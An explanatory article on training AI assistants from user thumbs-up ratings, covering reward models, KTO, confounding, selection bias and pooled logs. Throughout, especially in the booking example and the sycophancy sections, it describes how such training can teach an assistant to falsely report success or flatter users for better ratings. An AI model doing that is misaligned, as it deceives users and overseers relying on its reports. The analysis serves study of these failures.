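# Training AI assistants on user ratings that reflect more than the response

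## What a user's rating measures and how it becomes a training signal

AI assistants such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that write text piece by piece. Developers train these models partly on people's judgements of their answers, a technique called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). These judgements have usually come from paid annotators, but companies now also collect them from users, through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, emoji reactions and records of what users do next. Users have tasks to finish, and their ratings reflect slow servers, broken tools, earlier expectations and mood as well as the response.

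Suppose a traveller asks an assistant to book a flight. The assistant calls a booking tool, an outside program it can operate, which returns an error because the airline's system is down. The assistant reports that the booking failed. The traveller, who did not see the tool and now has no ticket, clicks thumbs-down. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a booking tool that fails in this way in one of its training simulations.

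An engineer would want the traveller's thumbs-down to count against the tool that failed. But the training data may hold only the conversation and the rating, in which case the thumbs-down counts against the sentence in which the assistant admitted the failure. The rating does depend partly on what the assistant wrote, since the same traveller might well have clicked thumbs-up if the assistant had falsely said the ticket was booked, at least before discovering the truth. No developer should want a model to learn from this dependence, because it favours a false report of success over an honest report of failure.

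### From the click to the model

A *user signal* is anything a user does that a developer reads as a judgement of a response. *Explicit feedback* is a rating that the user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *Implicit feedback* is behaviour from which the developer infers how satisfied the user is, such as copying the answer, accepting a suggested edit or sending an angry follow-up. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) also lists the time a user spends on a page, closing the tab and asking the same question again. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, calls heart emoji "implicit" signals, but they are explicit feedback by the definition above, because a user leaves one deliberately by holding a finger on the message and picking the heart.

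Researchers call the language model a *policy* because it can be treated as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response to a given prompt. Training on feedback shifts those probabilities. Users can't rate every response the policy tries during training, so developers usually train a separate *reward model* to predict ratings or preferences, and use its score in place of a user's rating. Han and colleagues label each response from the live product 1 if it received a heart and 0 if it did not. They then train a classifier on the conversation so far, the response and the label, and use the predicted probability of a heart as one reward alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety.

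The step after that is reinforcement learning. As OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes it, the developer gives the model a prompt, has it write responses, rates them according to the reward signals, and updates the model so that higher-rated responses become more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. The usual objective also carries a brake:

average reward − β × (divergence from the starting model)

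The divergence measures how far the new response probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets how strongly the training objective penalizes that movement. Without this penalty, the policy could drift into text that the reward model scores highly but people find poorly written.

Feedback is *on-policy* when it concerns responses from the version of the model that the developer is training. Lambert notes that people who work with preference data use the word more loosely, for responses from the current family of models. A developer can get on-policy data from real users by releasing a model, collecting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, retraining the model and releasing it again. After the first round, users rate responses from a model trained on the previous round's ratings.

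### Pairs and single thumbs

Much of the standard theory of reward models assumes that a person has compared two responses to one prompt. The Bradley-Terry model turns such comparisons into scores. For a prompt x and responses A and B, it sets

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the score the reward model learns, and σ converts the difference between two scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of one point gives about 0.73, and a lead of three points gives about 0.95. Training minimises −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) over the recorded comparisons, which raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's.

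The formula uses only the difference between the scores of A and B. If a slow server irritates a user enough to take two points off both responses, the predicted preference does not change. A *within-prompt comparison*, in which the same user judges two responses to the same prompt at the same time, is useful because it cancels influences that affect both scores equally.

A thumb on a single response has no partner to subtract. A classifier of the kind that Han and colleagues train amounts to

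P(thumbs-up) = σ(s(x, y))

for a single response y with score s. A response with a score of 1 should draw a thumbs-up about 73 per cent of the time. Take two points off for the slow server and the figure falls to about 27 per cent, with not a word of the response changed. A classifier that sees only the text has to explain the drop by something in the text, or else average it away over many other examples.

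Products mostly collect the single kind. Williams and colleagues point out that companies generally get thumbs rather than paired comparisons from their users, so the standard paired method does not directly apply. One can train a classifier first, as Meta did, or skip the reward model and adjust the policy on the thumbs themselves. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, introduced, takes the direct way. It needs only a label on each response, desirable or undesirable. The method first computes how much more likely the response has become since the start of training:

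r = log (probability under the current policy / probability under the starting model)

It compares r with a reference point z₀, an estimate of how far the current policy has moved overall, and gives the response a value:

- λ × σ(β(r − z₀)) if the label is desirable
- λ × σ(β(z₀ − r)) if it is undesirable

The weight λ can differ between the two labels, and β controls how quickly the value levels off. The loss is the average of λ minus the value. Minimising it raises the probability of responses rated thumbs-up and lowers the probability of those rated thumbs-down. The method is named after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point.

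In practice, the algorithm estimates z₀ from the policy's own probabilities over a small batch of unrelated examples. The estimate includes nothing about the user's circumstances, so z₀ does not correct for server problems that affect a rating. Under KTO, the traveller's thumbs-down therefore trains the model to make the honest failure report less likely. Ethayarajh and colleagues also show that adding to every reward an amount that depends only on the prompt leaves all Bradley-Terry preferences unchanged, but changes the values in KTO's sense if the reference point stays fixed.

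Subtracting one rating from the other in a pair cancels the effect of an outside event only if the event lowers both ratings equally. In the booking case, a failed tool lowers the rating of an honest report considerably but doesn't lower the rating of a false confirmation, as long as the user cannot see the failure.

### The ratings that nobody gave

In statistical terms, a *potential outcome* is the rating that a user would have given to a particular response in the same situation. Each user has one for every response the assistant might have produced. For that user, the effect of choosing one response over another is the difference between the two potential outcomes. Hernán and Robins (2020), in *Causal Inference*, give the example of heart-transplant patients, each of whom has two potential outcomes: whether they would live with the operation and whether they would live without it. Only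 one of the two is ever observed, so nobody can compute the effect for an individual from the data.

Suppose two travellers each click thumbs-down after an assistant honestly reports that it failed to do what they asked. The first would have clicked thumbs-up if the assistant had falsely confirmed success. The second has had a terrible day and would have clicked thumbs-down on any response. The choice of response affected only the first traveller's rating, but the log records both ratings identically.

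At best, data can show how the average rating across a population of users would differ if the assistant had given all of them one response rather than another. Whether a log can show this depends on how the other influences on a rating relate to the responses.

### Five kinds of influence

An *outside cause* is anything that affects a rating but isn't caused by the response, such as the user's mood. A user who slept badly may rate everything a little lower. Bad sleep is *independent noise* if it is unrelated to which response the assistant gave and to who leaves a rating, and if it lowers every response's rating by the same amount. Independent noise makes ratings vary more, so a developer needs more of them to detect a given difference, but on average it doesn't favor any response over another.

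An outside cause of ratings becomes a *confounder* when it is also linked to which response appears. Suppose a company switches to a smaller model at busy hours, and the smaller model writes shorter answers. Busy servers also make people wait, and waiting lowers ratings, so short answers get lower ratings in the log even if users don't care about length. The busy hour influences both the response and the rating, and Hernán and Robins define confounding through such common causes. Prior expectation can also be a confounder. If a company announces a new version as a great advance, everyone who uses that version has also seen the announcement, so comparing its ratings with the old version's mixes the effect of the announcement with the effect of the new version.

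Users can confound their own ratings, because they both write the prompts and rate the responses. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of medical experts, who ask about niche topics, get answers full of jargon, and like jargon more than other people do. A reward model trained without information about the user may learn to score jargon highly for everyone. Paired comparisons don't fix this, because the experts prefer the more technical answer.

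The standard remedy for confounding is random assignment. An *A/B test* is a live experiment that assigns users at random to two versions of a product. Because the assignment doesn't depend on server load or medical training, neither can systematically favour one version. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) adds a condition from medicine, that participants should not know which group they are in. If an assistant displays its version name, users' expectations could bias their ratings.

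The failed booking is a different kind of influence, *an event whose effect on the rating depends on what the response says*. The airline's system may fail at random, regardless of what the assistant writes, so the failure need not be a confounder. It still changes which words earn the better rating, because the true answer is also the pleasing one when the tool works but not when it fails. Hernán and Robins discuss effects that vary with circumstances as effect modification, and task outcomes often act this way. A programmer whose tests fail because of somebody else's bug may give a lower rating to an assistant that points out the failure than to one that keeps quiet. Users' expectations can have a similar effect, since someone who expects the assistant to know everything may resent "I'm not sure" where a more sceptical user would welcome it.

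*Selection into rating* concerns which responses get a rating at all. Most users never click, and those who do are not a random sample. The resulting distortion is *selection bias*. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, write the problem as a product:

observed feedback = preference × action

Each factor is 0 or 1. When copying is the signal, a copy appears only if the user liked the response and was inclined to act. If there is no copy, the user may have disliked the response, or may have liked it and only read it. People often copy a good factual answer into their notes but rarely copy a line from a friendly chat, however much they enjoyed it, so treating a missing copy as dislike would penalise friendly chat. The relevant quantity is a *propensity*, which is the probability, given what is known about the case, that the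 system showed a response or that the response drew a rating. Wang and colleagues are concerned with the propensity to draw feedback. The propensity to be shown matters when a developer compares responses that appeared at different rates.

Selection can also create correlations. Suppose users click only when an answer is poor or when they are in a foul mood. Every rating of a good answer then comes from someone in a foul mood. Mood and quality are therefore correlated among raters, even though they are unrelated among users at large, and good answers look worse than they are. *Regression and Causality* (2020) also calls this problem collider bias, because the click is a common effect of mood and quality, or a "collider" in the language of causal diagrams.

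Finally, a *mediator* is something the response causes that in turn affects the rating. Suppose an assistant suggests a fix, the program runs, and the programmer clicks thumbs-up. The task outcome is a mediator, and adjusting for it would discard most of what makes the rating useful. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* explains that controlling for a confounder removes a distortion, while controlling for a mediator removes part of the effect one wants to measure. Correcting ratings for task outcome is therefore a bad idea until someone has worked out what caused the outcome.

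### Two kinds of latency

Latency, the time a user waits, needs the same care, because a single number in the log can hold both an outside cause and a mediator. Roughly,

wait = time in the queue + length of the answer × time per word

The queue comes from server load, not from the response. It is noise if load is unrelated to which response appears, and a confounder if the two are related, as when the smaller model is used at busy hours. The extra wait for a longer answer is a mediator, because length is a property of the response. These two parts of the wait are not quite as separate as the formula suggests. A busy server also writes each word more slowly, which delays a long answer more than a short one, so the effect of load then depends on the response.

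If a log keeps only the total wait, a developer cannot tell these apart. Storing queue time, answer length and writing speed separately may make that possible. The developer still has to decide whether to remove the effect of the wait, which is a mediator between answer length and rating. If users dislike long answers because of the wait, that is a real drawback today, but it may vanish with faster hardware. A developer might remove the effect to learn which answer people would prefer to read, but should leave it in to learn which answer serves them best on the present system. It also isn't obvious whether a longer wait lowers or raises ratings. Lambert remarks that a user may think a model less intelligent if it replies too fast, even though people want their answers sooner.

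### A rating the response caused by bad means

The second traveller would have clicked thumbs-down on anything, so the choice of response did not cause the rating. Better records or random assignment can help with this attribution problem. The first traveller is a harder case because there is no statistical error to correct. That person would have given a false confirmation a thumbs-up, and the false confirmation would have been the true cause of the rating.

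*Sycophancy* means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their own interests. Flattery is the familiar form, but OpenAI also counts validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. *Feedback gaming* is the wider term for getting good ratings by influencing or deceiving the rater instead of by helping. The model need not plan to do this. If one of the sampled responses happens to contain a false confirmation and gets a better rating, training makes false confirmations more likely.

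Even an analyst who knew every potential outcome for every user, and could remove the effects of server load, mood, expectation and selection without error, would find that the false confirmation in the booking case gets higher ratings than the honest report. Training on the cleaned ratings would reinforce the false confirmation more efficiently, because those ratings would contain less noise. Removing outside causes makes a rating a better measure of how the response affected the user's verdict. To find out whether the response deserved that verdict, someone still has to check what the user could not see, which in this case is whether the ticket exists.

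## Theory: when an outside cause misleads training and when it only adds noise

To work out when an outside cause biases training and when it only adds noise, write the rating of response y to prompt x as

r = q(x, y) + h(Z) + error

Here q(x, y) is the part of the rating that depends on the response, Z is an outside cause such as server load or mood, and h(Z) is the amount Z adds to or subtracts from the rating. The error is the remaining variation, which averages zero for any given prompt, response and Z. If the rating is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, r is 1 or 0, and q and h contribute to the probability of a thumbs-up.

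### Why an independent cause cancels

Reinforcement learning changes the model's parameters in the direction that raises the average rating fastest. For a policy π, this direction is the *policy gradient*:

gradient = E[r × ∇log π(y | x)]

E is an average over prompts, ratings and the responses the policy writes. The term ∇log π(y | x) is the change in parameters that makes response y more likely, and the response's rating scales this change. The outside cause adds E[h(Z) × ∇log π(y | x)] to the average.

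Suppose that Z is independent of y given x, meaning that for a given prompt, Z carries no information about which response the model wrote. For each prompt the average of the product is then the product of the averages:

E[h(Z) | x] × E[∇log π(y | x) | x]

The second factor is always zero. Since ∇log π equals ∇π / π,

Σ π(y | x) × ∇log π(y | x) = Σ ∇π(y | x) = ∇ Σ π(y | x) = ∇1 = 0

The probabilities of all responses add up to 1, so raising some must lower others, and a bonus given equally to every response has no net effect. *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2013) gives this derivation for a constant offset, which researchers call a *baseline*. Developers routinely subtract one, such as the average rating, to make the updates vary less. The term still cancels if Z depends on the prompt, for example if tired people ask harder questions late at night,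 because the calculation treats each prompt separately.

The outside cause still adds variance. For example, a policy might write a good response, worth 1 point, or a bad one, worth 0, with equal probability. If its only parameter is the log-odds of the good response, the gradient of the log-probability is +0.5 for the good response and −0.5 for the bad one. Multiplying this gradient by the rating gives an estimate of 0.5 or 0, which averages 0.25. If the user's mood also adds or subtracts two points at random, the four equally likely estimates are 1.5, −0.5, −1 and 1. They still average 0.25, but the variance rises from 0.0625 to 1.0625, so the developer needs 17 times as many ratings for the same precision.

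A baseline for the prompt can remove the average of h(Z), but not its swings from one user to the next. *Machine Learning* (2025), a lecture note, suggests replacing the noisy rating with a prediction from a model trained on many ratings, which is the job of a reward model. Given enough single ratings, such a model learns

q(x, y) + E[h(Z) | x, y]

If Z is independent of the response given the prompt, the second term depends only on the prompt and cancels when training compares responses to the same prompt. Otherwise, the difference between the scores of responses A and B is wrong by E[h(Z) | x, A] − E[h(Z) | x, B]. More data makes the reward model's estimate more precise but does not remove this error.

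### Noise in a training run of finite length

The derivation concerns the average update, but a real run takes a limited number of steps, and each step changes what the model writes next. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) showed that adding a constant to every reward can then change the outcome. They used bandit problems, in which an algorithm repeatedly picks one of a few options and receives a reward. With two options worth 1 and 0, they added one point to both rewards and ran the algorithm 100 times for 200 steps. Depending on the step size, 5, 14 or 22 per cent of the runs settled on the worse option. Every reward was now positive, so picking either option made the algorithm more likely to pick it again, and a run that happened to pick the worse option several times early on could get stuck on it.

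Variance alone does not explain this. On a problem with three options, Chung and colleagues compared two offsets that gave updates of equal variance. Some runs with one offset ended on the second-best option, while every run with the other found the best. These results are for natural policy gradient, a variant that takes very large steps after rare choices. For the ordinary gradient on the problem with two options, they proved that training converges to the better one. So the assumption that an outside cause only adds noise is safest when steps are small and the baseline is sensible.

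An outside cause can also flip a thumb outright. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed such flips under Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that samples several responses to a prompt and scores each against the group's average. The outcome turns on one number:

J = P(reward | good response) − P(reward | bad response)

The probability p of a bad response changes at the rate −η × (J / σ) × p²(1 − p)², where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. When J is positive, training removes bad responses, more slowly the smaller J is. When J is zero, the policy drifts, and when J is negative, bad responses take over. Rad and colleagues trained a small language model on Python tasks with deliberately corrupted test results and saw this reversal at J = 0, as the formula predicts. If users' moods leave good answers with a thumbs-up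 rate of 70 per cent and bad ones with 40 per cent, J is 0.3 and learning only slows. If an honest report of a failed booking gets a thumbs-up 20 per cent of the time and a false confirmation 80 per cent, J is −0.6 and training removes the honest report.

Researchers disagree about whether noise is harmless as long as J stays positive. The analysis by Rad and colleagues predicts the same final accuracy as with clean rewards, whereas *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) derives that training converges to a worse end point. Experimental results also differ. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports peak scores close to the clean baseline with 5 per cent noise, while *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found measurable losses at 20 to 30 per cent and no safe threshold. All of this work uses automatic checkers instead of users, and "noise"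 may not mean the same thing throughout. If rewards are flipped at random each time, the errors are independent of the response, but a wrong entry in an answer key rewards the same mistake every time the model makes it, which is a bias by the definition used here.

### Pooled logs

The proof assumes that the responses come from the policy being trained, which doesn't hold for a log that pools several model versions. If an older model μ wrote the responses, the sum that came to zero becomes Σ μ(y | x) × ∇log π(y | x), which is the update for training the new model to imitate the old one's responses. Suppose the old model wrote response A 90 per cent of the time and the new one writes it half the time. Each point that a good mood adds to every rating then pushes the new model towards A with a strength of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, even if A is no better than the alternative. A bad mood, which lowers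 every rating, pushes it away from A.

*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) notes that a baseline is harmless on fresh responses but changes the direction of learning on old ones. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) interprets a lowered baseline as imitation of an older version of the model. In *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) split the update exactly into a part that compares responses and a part that imitates the logged responses. They prove that there are only two ways to make the best policy a resting point of such training. One is to reweight each logged response by how likely the new policy is to write it compared with the old, but the variance of these weights typically grows exponentially with the length of the text. The other is to combine the penalty for moving away from the starting model with a baseline that,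 at the best policy, equals the average reward for the prompt, including the penalty. They also show that a small, deliberate shift toward imitation protects against overrating responses that the log barely covers.

The analysis assumes the reward is a fixed function of the prompt and the response. Subtracting a prompt's average rating removes an offset that all versions share, but it leaves an offset that mostly affects one version.

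### An outage that makes the better version look worse

Suppose a company releases version B of its assistant shortly before a long outage. In normal hours, users give version A a thumbs-up 60 per cent of the time and version B 70 per cent. During the outage, the rates fall to 30 and 40 per cent. Most of A's ratings come from normal hours and most of B's from the outage.

| | Version A | Version B |
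|---|---|---|
| Normal hours | 54 of 90 (60%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Outage | 3 of 10 (30%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
| All ratings | 57 of 100 (57%) | 46 of 100 (46%) |

B's average rating is 10 points higher than A's both during the outage and outside it, but 11 points lower when all the ratings are pooled. The outage lowers either version's ratings by 30 points, and 80 per cent of B's ratings were given during the outage, against 10 per cent of A's, so the pooled difference is 10 − (0.8 − 0.1) × 30 = −11. A reward model that sees only the text will learn to score highly whatever distinguishes A's writing from B's, perhaps shorter answers.

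Adjusting for the outage means averaging each version's scores in the two conditions using the same weights for both versions. Of the 200 ratings, 55 per cent come from normal hours and 45 per cent from the outage. With those weights, A scores 0.55 × 60 + 0.45 × 30 = 46.5 and B scores 0.55 × 70 + 0.45 × 40 = 56.5, a lead of 10 points for B. Any other shared weights would give the same lead, because B is 10 points ahead in both conditions.

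Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. *Deconfounding Reinforcement Learning in Observational Settings* (2018) illustrates it with two treatments for kidney stones, one of which does better on small stones and on large stones but worse overall. The problem is older than AI assistants in live products. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) used causal inference to predict how changes would affect the system that places ads on Bing.

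The adjustment works only if someone recorded when the outage happened and if both versions have ratings from both conditions. It also assumes that the version did not cause the outage. If B overloaded the servers, the outage is a mediator, and adjusting for it would hide a real fault. The percentages above are treated as true rates. In an actual log of this size, A's outage figure would come from ten ratings, and the adjusted lead of 10 points would have a standard error of about 9 points.

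### Thumbs-up only, and one response per prompt

A developer may keep only the responses that earned a thumbs-up and train the model to imitate them. With ratings of 0 and 1, one small step of this on fresh responses moves the model in the right direction on average, since responses with a thumbs-down would contribute nothing to the update anyway. Many steps on a fixed set cause a problem, because the model converges on the mix of responses in that set. Each response's share of the mix is proportional to how often the old model wrote it times its chance of a thumbs-up. If the old model wrote two responses equally often and they earn a thumbs-up 60 and 30 per cent of the time, the new model will write the better one two-thirds of the time. If a holiday mood unrelated to the responses raises those rates to 90 and 60 per cent, the better response's share falls to 60 per cent.

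*Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) calculates the weights that ratings of 0 and 1 receive when a developer shifts the baseline. If 60 per cent of a prompt's ratings are thumbs-up, subtracting the average rating gives each thumbs-up a weight of 0.4 and each thumbs-down a weight of −0.6. Keeping only the thumbs-up responses is equivalent to lowering the baseline from 0.6 to 0, which makes the weights 1 and 0. Training then makes every kept response more likely, whatever its quality, much as in the runs that settled on the worthless option. In the outage log, 57 of the 103 kept responses would come from the worse version.

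Subtracting the average for each prompt requires several ratings of that prompt. A deployed assistant seldom gets them, because users write their own prompts and usually see one response. *Exposure-Based Reinforcement Learning to Rank* (2026) notes that a baseline for each context is hard to estimate when contexts are often unique, and that a single average over all the data is often used instead. If a thumbs-up counts as 1, a thumbs-down counts as 0, and 60 per cent of all ratings are thumbs-up, a decent response that gets a thumbs-down during an outage enters the update with a weight of −0.6, regardless of its content.

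On fresh responses, these accidents still average out across prompts, provided the outage is independent of what the model writes. But each prompt has only one response and one rating, so nothing in the data separates the effect of the outage from the effect of the response. A large model that trains on the same log several times can fit the accident itself. After the first updates, the logged responses are also no longer fresh samples from the policy, so the offset no longer cancels.

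### When circumstances change what pleases

The sum q(x, y) + h(Z) is correct only if the outside cause Z changes every response's rating equally. More generally, the rating is q(x, y, Z), and training on fresh responses favours those with the highest average rating across values of Z. Z can then mislead training even when it is independent of the response, as with the failed booking. Suppose the booking tool fails at random one time in ten, and that when it fails, a false confirmation gets 80 per cent thumbs-up and an honest report gets 20 per cent. Compared with reporting failures honestly, always confirming raises the average thumbs-up rate by 0.1 × 60 = 6 percentage points.

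Other interactions are less harmful. If server load lowers the score by two points before the logistic function σ converts it to a probability, a response with a score of 3 falls from 95 to 73 per cent thumbs-up, and one with a score of 1 falls from 73 to 27 per cent. The gap widens from 22 to 46 percentage points, but the better response stays ahead with or without the load, so averaging over load that is independent of the response can't reverse the order.

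In the same notation, a within-prompt comparison cancels an additive outside cause:

[q(x, A) + h(Z)] − [q(x, B) + h(Z)] = q(x, A) − q(x, B)

The subtraction fails if Z differs between the two responses, for example when a user waits longer for the response on the right, or reads the left response first and judges the right one against it. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that people may systematically value the response on one side more highly. Randomising which response appears on which side prevents this habit from favouring either model.

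They doubt that effects of the prompt are often additive, and give conciseness as an example. A response loses points in proportion to the square of the distance between its conciseness and the ideal for the task. Suppose the ideal is 8 for a summary and 3 for a story, and compare a response at 7 with one at 4. For the summary, they lose 1 and 16 points, so the more concise response wins. For the story, they lose 16 and 1, so the less concise response wins. Subtracting one response's score from the other's doesn't prevent this reversal.

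### What a preference log has to satisfy

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar state the conditions under which paired preferences have a causal meaning. In their setup, the treatment is the prompt together with the two responses, and the outcome is the person's choice. Each combination of texts has a potential outcome, which is the choice the person would make if shown those texts.

*Consistency* means that the recorded choice is the one the person would make if shown exactly the recorded texts. An outage that cuts a response off halfway would violate it if the log stores the full text. *Unconfoundedness* means that the texts a person received are unrelated to what that person would choose. *Positivity* means that every combination of prompt and responses had a chance above 0 and below 1 of appearing. If all three hold, the share of people shown A and B who chose A equals the share who would choose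 A if everyone saw the pair.

Unconfoundedness fails in the example of the medical experts, because they both ask about niche topics and like jargon. A developer who knows which users are experts can compare responses separately among experts and among everyone else, as with the outage. Positivity must then hold within each group, a condition called *overlap*. If laypeople never receive answers full of jargon, the developer cannot learn from the log what laypeople would think of such answers.

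Text data can't satisfy positivity literally, because almost every combination of prompt and responses occurs once or never. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore assume that a smaller set of *latent features*, such as topic, length and correctness, captures everything in the texts that affects the reward. A reward model can then score an unfamiliar response using what it learned from others with the same features. This is a strong assumption, because the features must omit nothing that affects the reward and every combination of them must occur. Complete answers are rarely succinct, for example, so a log may contain few that are both.

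They tested the effect of such correlations on UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores responses from 0 to 5 on several qualities. They generated preferences from a fixed formula, one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, and trained reward models on sets of 15,000 pairs, varying the correlation between the two qualities. With a correlation of zero, the model predicted 69.3 per cent of choices on test pairs like those in its training set and 64.5 per cent on pairs where the qualities conflicted. With a correlation of 0.9, the figures were 67.6 and 57.8 per cent. An ordinary test would have shown a drop of less than two points, while accuracy on the conflicting pairs fell by almost seven. In UltraFeedback as a whole, the correlation is 0.63.

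Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's main experiment concerns confounding by what users want. It uses HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The prompts also differ, because people interested in harmlessness tried to provoke bad behaviour. A version with synthetic labels adds the missing judgements, so every pair of responses is judged on both objectives. This let them vary how often the type of prompt matched the rater's objective, from half the time, which removes the confounding, to always, as in the original data. Each training set had 30,000 examples.

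They compared three reward models, all of which used the rater's objective. The *base* model received it as an extra input. The *multihead* model built a shared representation of the text, then scored it separately for each objective. The *adversarial* model added a second network trained to predict the objective from the representation, and a penalty whenever it succeeded, to remove information about the type of prompt. The table shows their percentage accuracy on the hard cases, where prompt type and objective did not match.

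| Training examples where prompt type matched objective | Base | Multihead | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0 | 62.9 | 63.7 |
| 80% | 56.7 | 58.6 | 61.3 |
| 90% | 55.9 | 56.3 | 58.9 |
| 100% | 54.9 | 53.8 | 53.5 |

Random guessing would score 50 per cent. The adversarial design helped most when a few mismatched examples remained. At 100 per cent confounding, where none remained, it did slightly worse than the plain model. Its accuracy on matched examples rose from 66.3 to 68.4 per cent as the confounding increased, so a developer who tested only on data like the training data would have seen an improvement. The task was easier in one respect than it would be in a real product, because the models were given each rater's objective, which a log of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings does not contain.

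### Averaging over differences nobody recorded

Random assignment of prompts would stop users' objectives from confounding the comparison, but users would still disagree. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied what a reward model learns when feedback depends on things missing from the model's input. They call these things *hidden context*, which includes the rater's identity, income and instructions, and the day of the week.

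They prove that when the training pairs are a uniform random sample, the Bradley-Terry method ranks responses by their *Borda count*, the average probability of beating the other candidates. Borda count is an old voting rule that does not always pick what a majority wants. Suppose three raters in five rank A above B above C, and the other two rank B above C above A. A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons with each rival. B wins 40 per cent against A and 100 per cent against C, an average of 70 per cent, so the reward model puts B first even though A beats every other option head to head. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the failures that preference training inherits from the voting rule.

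The count also leaves out how much people care. In an example by Siththaranjan and colleagues, a college adviser chatbot learns from its users whether to mention Pell Grants, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. Suppose 80 per cent of users are well off and find the information a slight nuisance, worth −1, while for the rest it is worth 20. Mentioning the grant is worth 3.2 points on average, but it loses four comparisons out of five, so the chatbot stops mentioning it. A regression on numerical ratings would recover the average. Comparing pairs removes the effect of the user's mood but also loses the strength of the preference, while a numerical rating keeps both. A thumbs up or down also keeps little of the strength, because it records only a yes or no.

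If hidden context disturbs each response's value separately, and the disturbances follow the same well-behaved distribution for all responses, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average value. This is the pairwise counterpart of the cancellation in the policy gradient. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that outside such cases, no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

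They also measured the effect on HH-RLHF, using prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A reward model trained only on helpfulness preferred the harmful answer in 52.4 per cent of cases, one trained only on harmlessness in 3.7 per cent, and one trained on both without labels to distinguish them in 25.1 per cent. They propose predicting a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. Ranking responses by the bottom of the range cut the rate to 13.4 per cent in the better of two versions, with accuracy on helpfulness two points below that of the standard model. A wide range indicates that something unrecorded affects the verdict, but the developer can't tell from it whether the cause is a clash of values, which the model should perhaps respect, or a slow server.

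### Reward models that learn the wrong cause

A reward model can go wrong even when its input contains everything relevant. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons between simulated robot movements, with labels computed from a known true reward. They then trained robots on the learned rewards and, for comparison, on the true ones.

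| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the example movements approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to favour a smaller signed distance between spoon and mouth, which in those examples meant that the spoon was closer. The robot therefore moved the spoon towards the head and even behind it, where the signed distance became negative. The learned rewards scored these failed policies above the ones trained on the true reward, so the problem was in the reward model and not in the later training. Optimisation had led the robots to movements absent from the comparisons, where the accidental pattern no longer matched the real cause.

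Two further experiments by Tien and colleagues are relevant to outside causes. In one, they disturbed the labels in several ways, such as flipping one in ten at random. Test accuracy stayed high but the robots' performance dropped sharply, which is a second reason to doubt that random noise is harmless in a finite dataset. In the other, they hid the food from the reward model in the feeding task. Success fell from 97.3 to 4.0 per cent, although a robot trained on the true reward reached 99.0 per cent, also without observing the food. The reward model had put more weight on its remaining inputs, such as joint angles. A reward model given a conversation but no record of the failed tool is in a similar position. The analogy is limited because the experiments used small networks and simulated robots, but the mechanism does not depend on the subject matter.

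One remedy is to ask people why they chose as they did. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* trains the reward model to score behaviour according to a stated reason, such as avoiding collisions, and reports up to 1.5 times the reward accuracy of other methods when circumstances change. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also recommend collecting reasons. If an assistant's users could mark "too slow" or "wrong answer", their ratings would separate two causes that a thumbs-down combines.

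### Flattery is part of the effect

Even an exact estimate of q(x, y) includes the credit that users give for flattery:

q(x, y) = credit for help + credit for flattery

The flattery term depends on the response, so it does not cancel in the policy gradient as h(Z) did. Suppose 65 per cent of users give a plain answer a thumbs-up and 80 per cent give one to a flattering answer with the same content. If the company shows the two answers at random, consistency, unconfoundedness and positivity can all hold, and the estimated effect of 15 percentage points is correct, but training on it makes the model flatter more.

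Watching users for longer may not reveal the problem. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a user who repeatedly chooses among options and learns from how well each seems to work. The paper proves that a user with a fixed distortion of perception behaves exactly like an undistorted user in a world with different success rates, so an observer who sees only the choices can do no better than chance at telling them apart. The observer can detect confirmation bias, where people discount bad results that contradict what they already believe, by deliberately making an option fail several times, because a biased user keeps choosing it after an undistorted user would have abandoned it. For some fixed distortions, even this test is uninformative. If an assistant succeeds half the time and its user mistakes one failure in five for a success, the user's choices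 follow the same pattern as those of an undistorted user whose assistant succeeds 60 per cent of the time.

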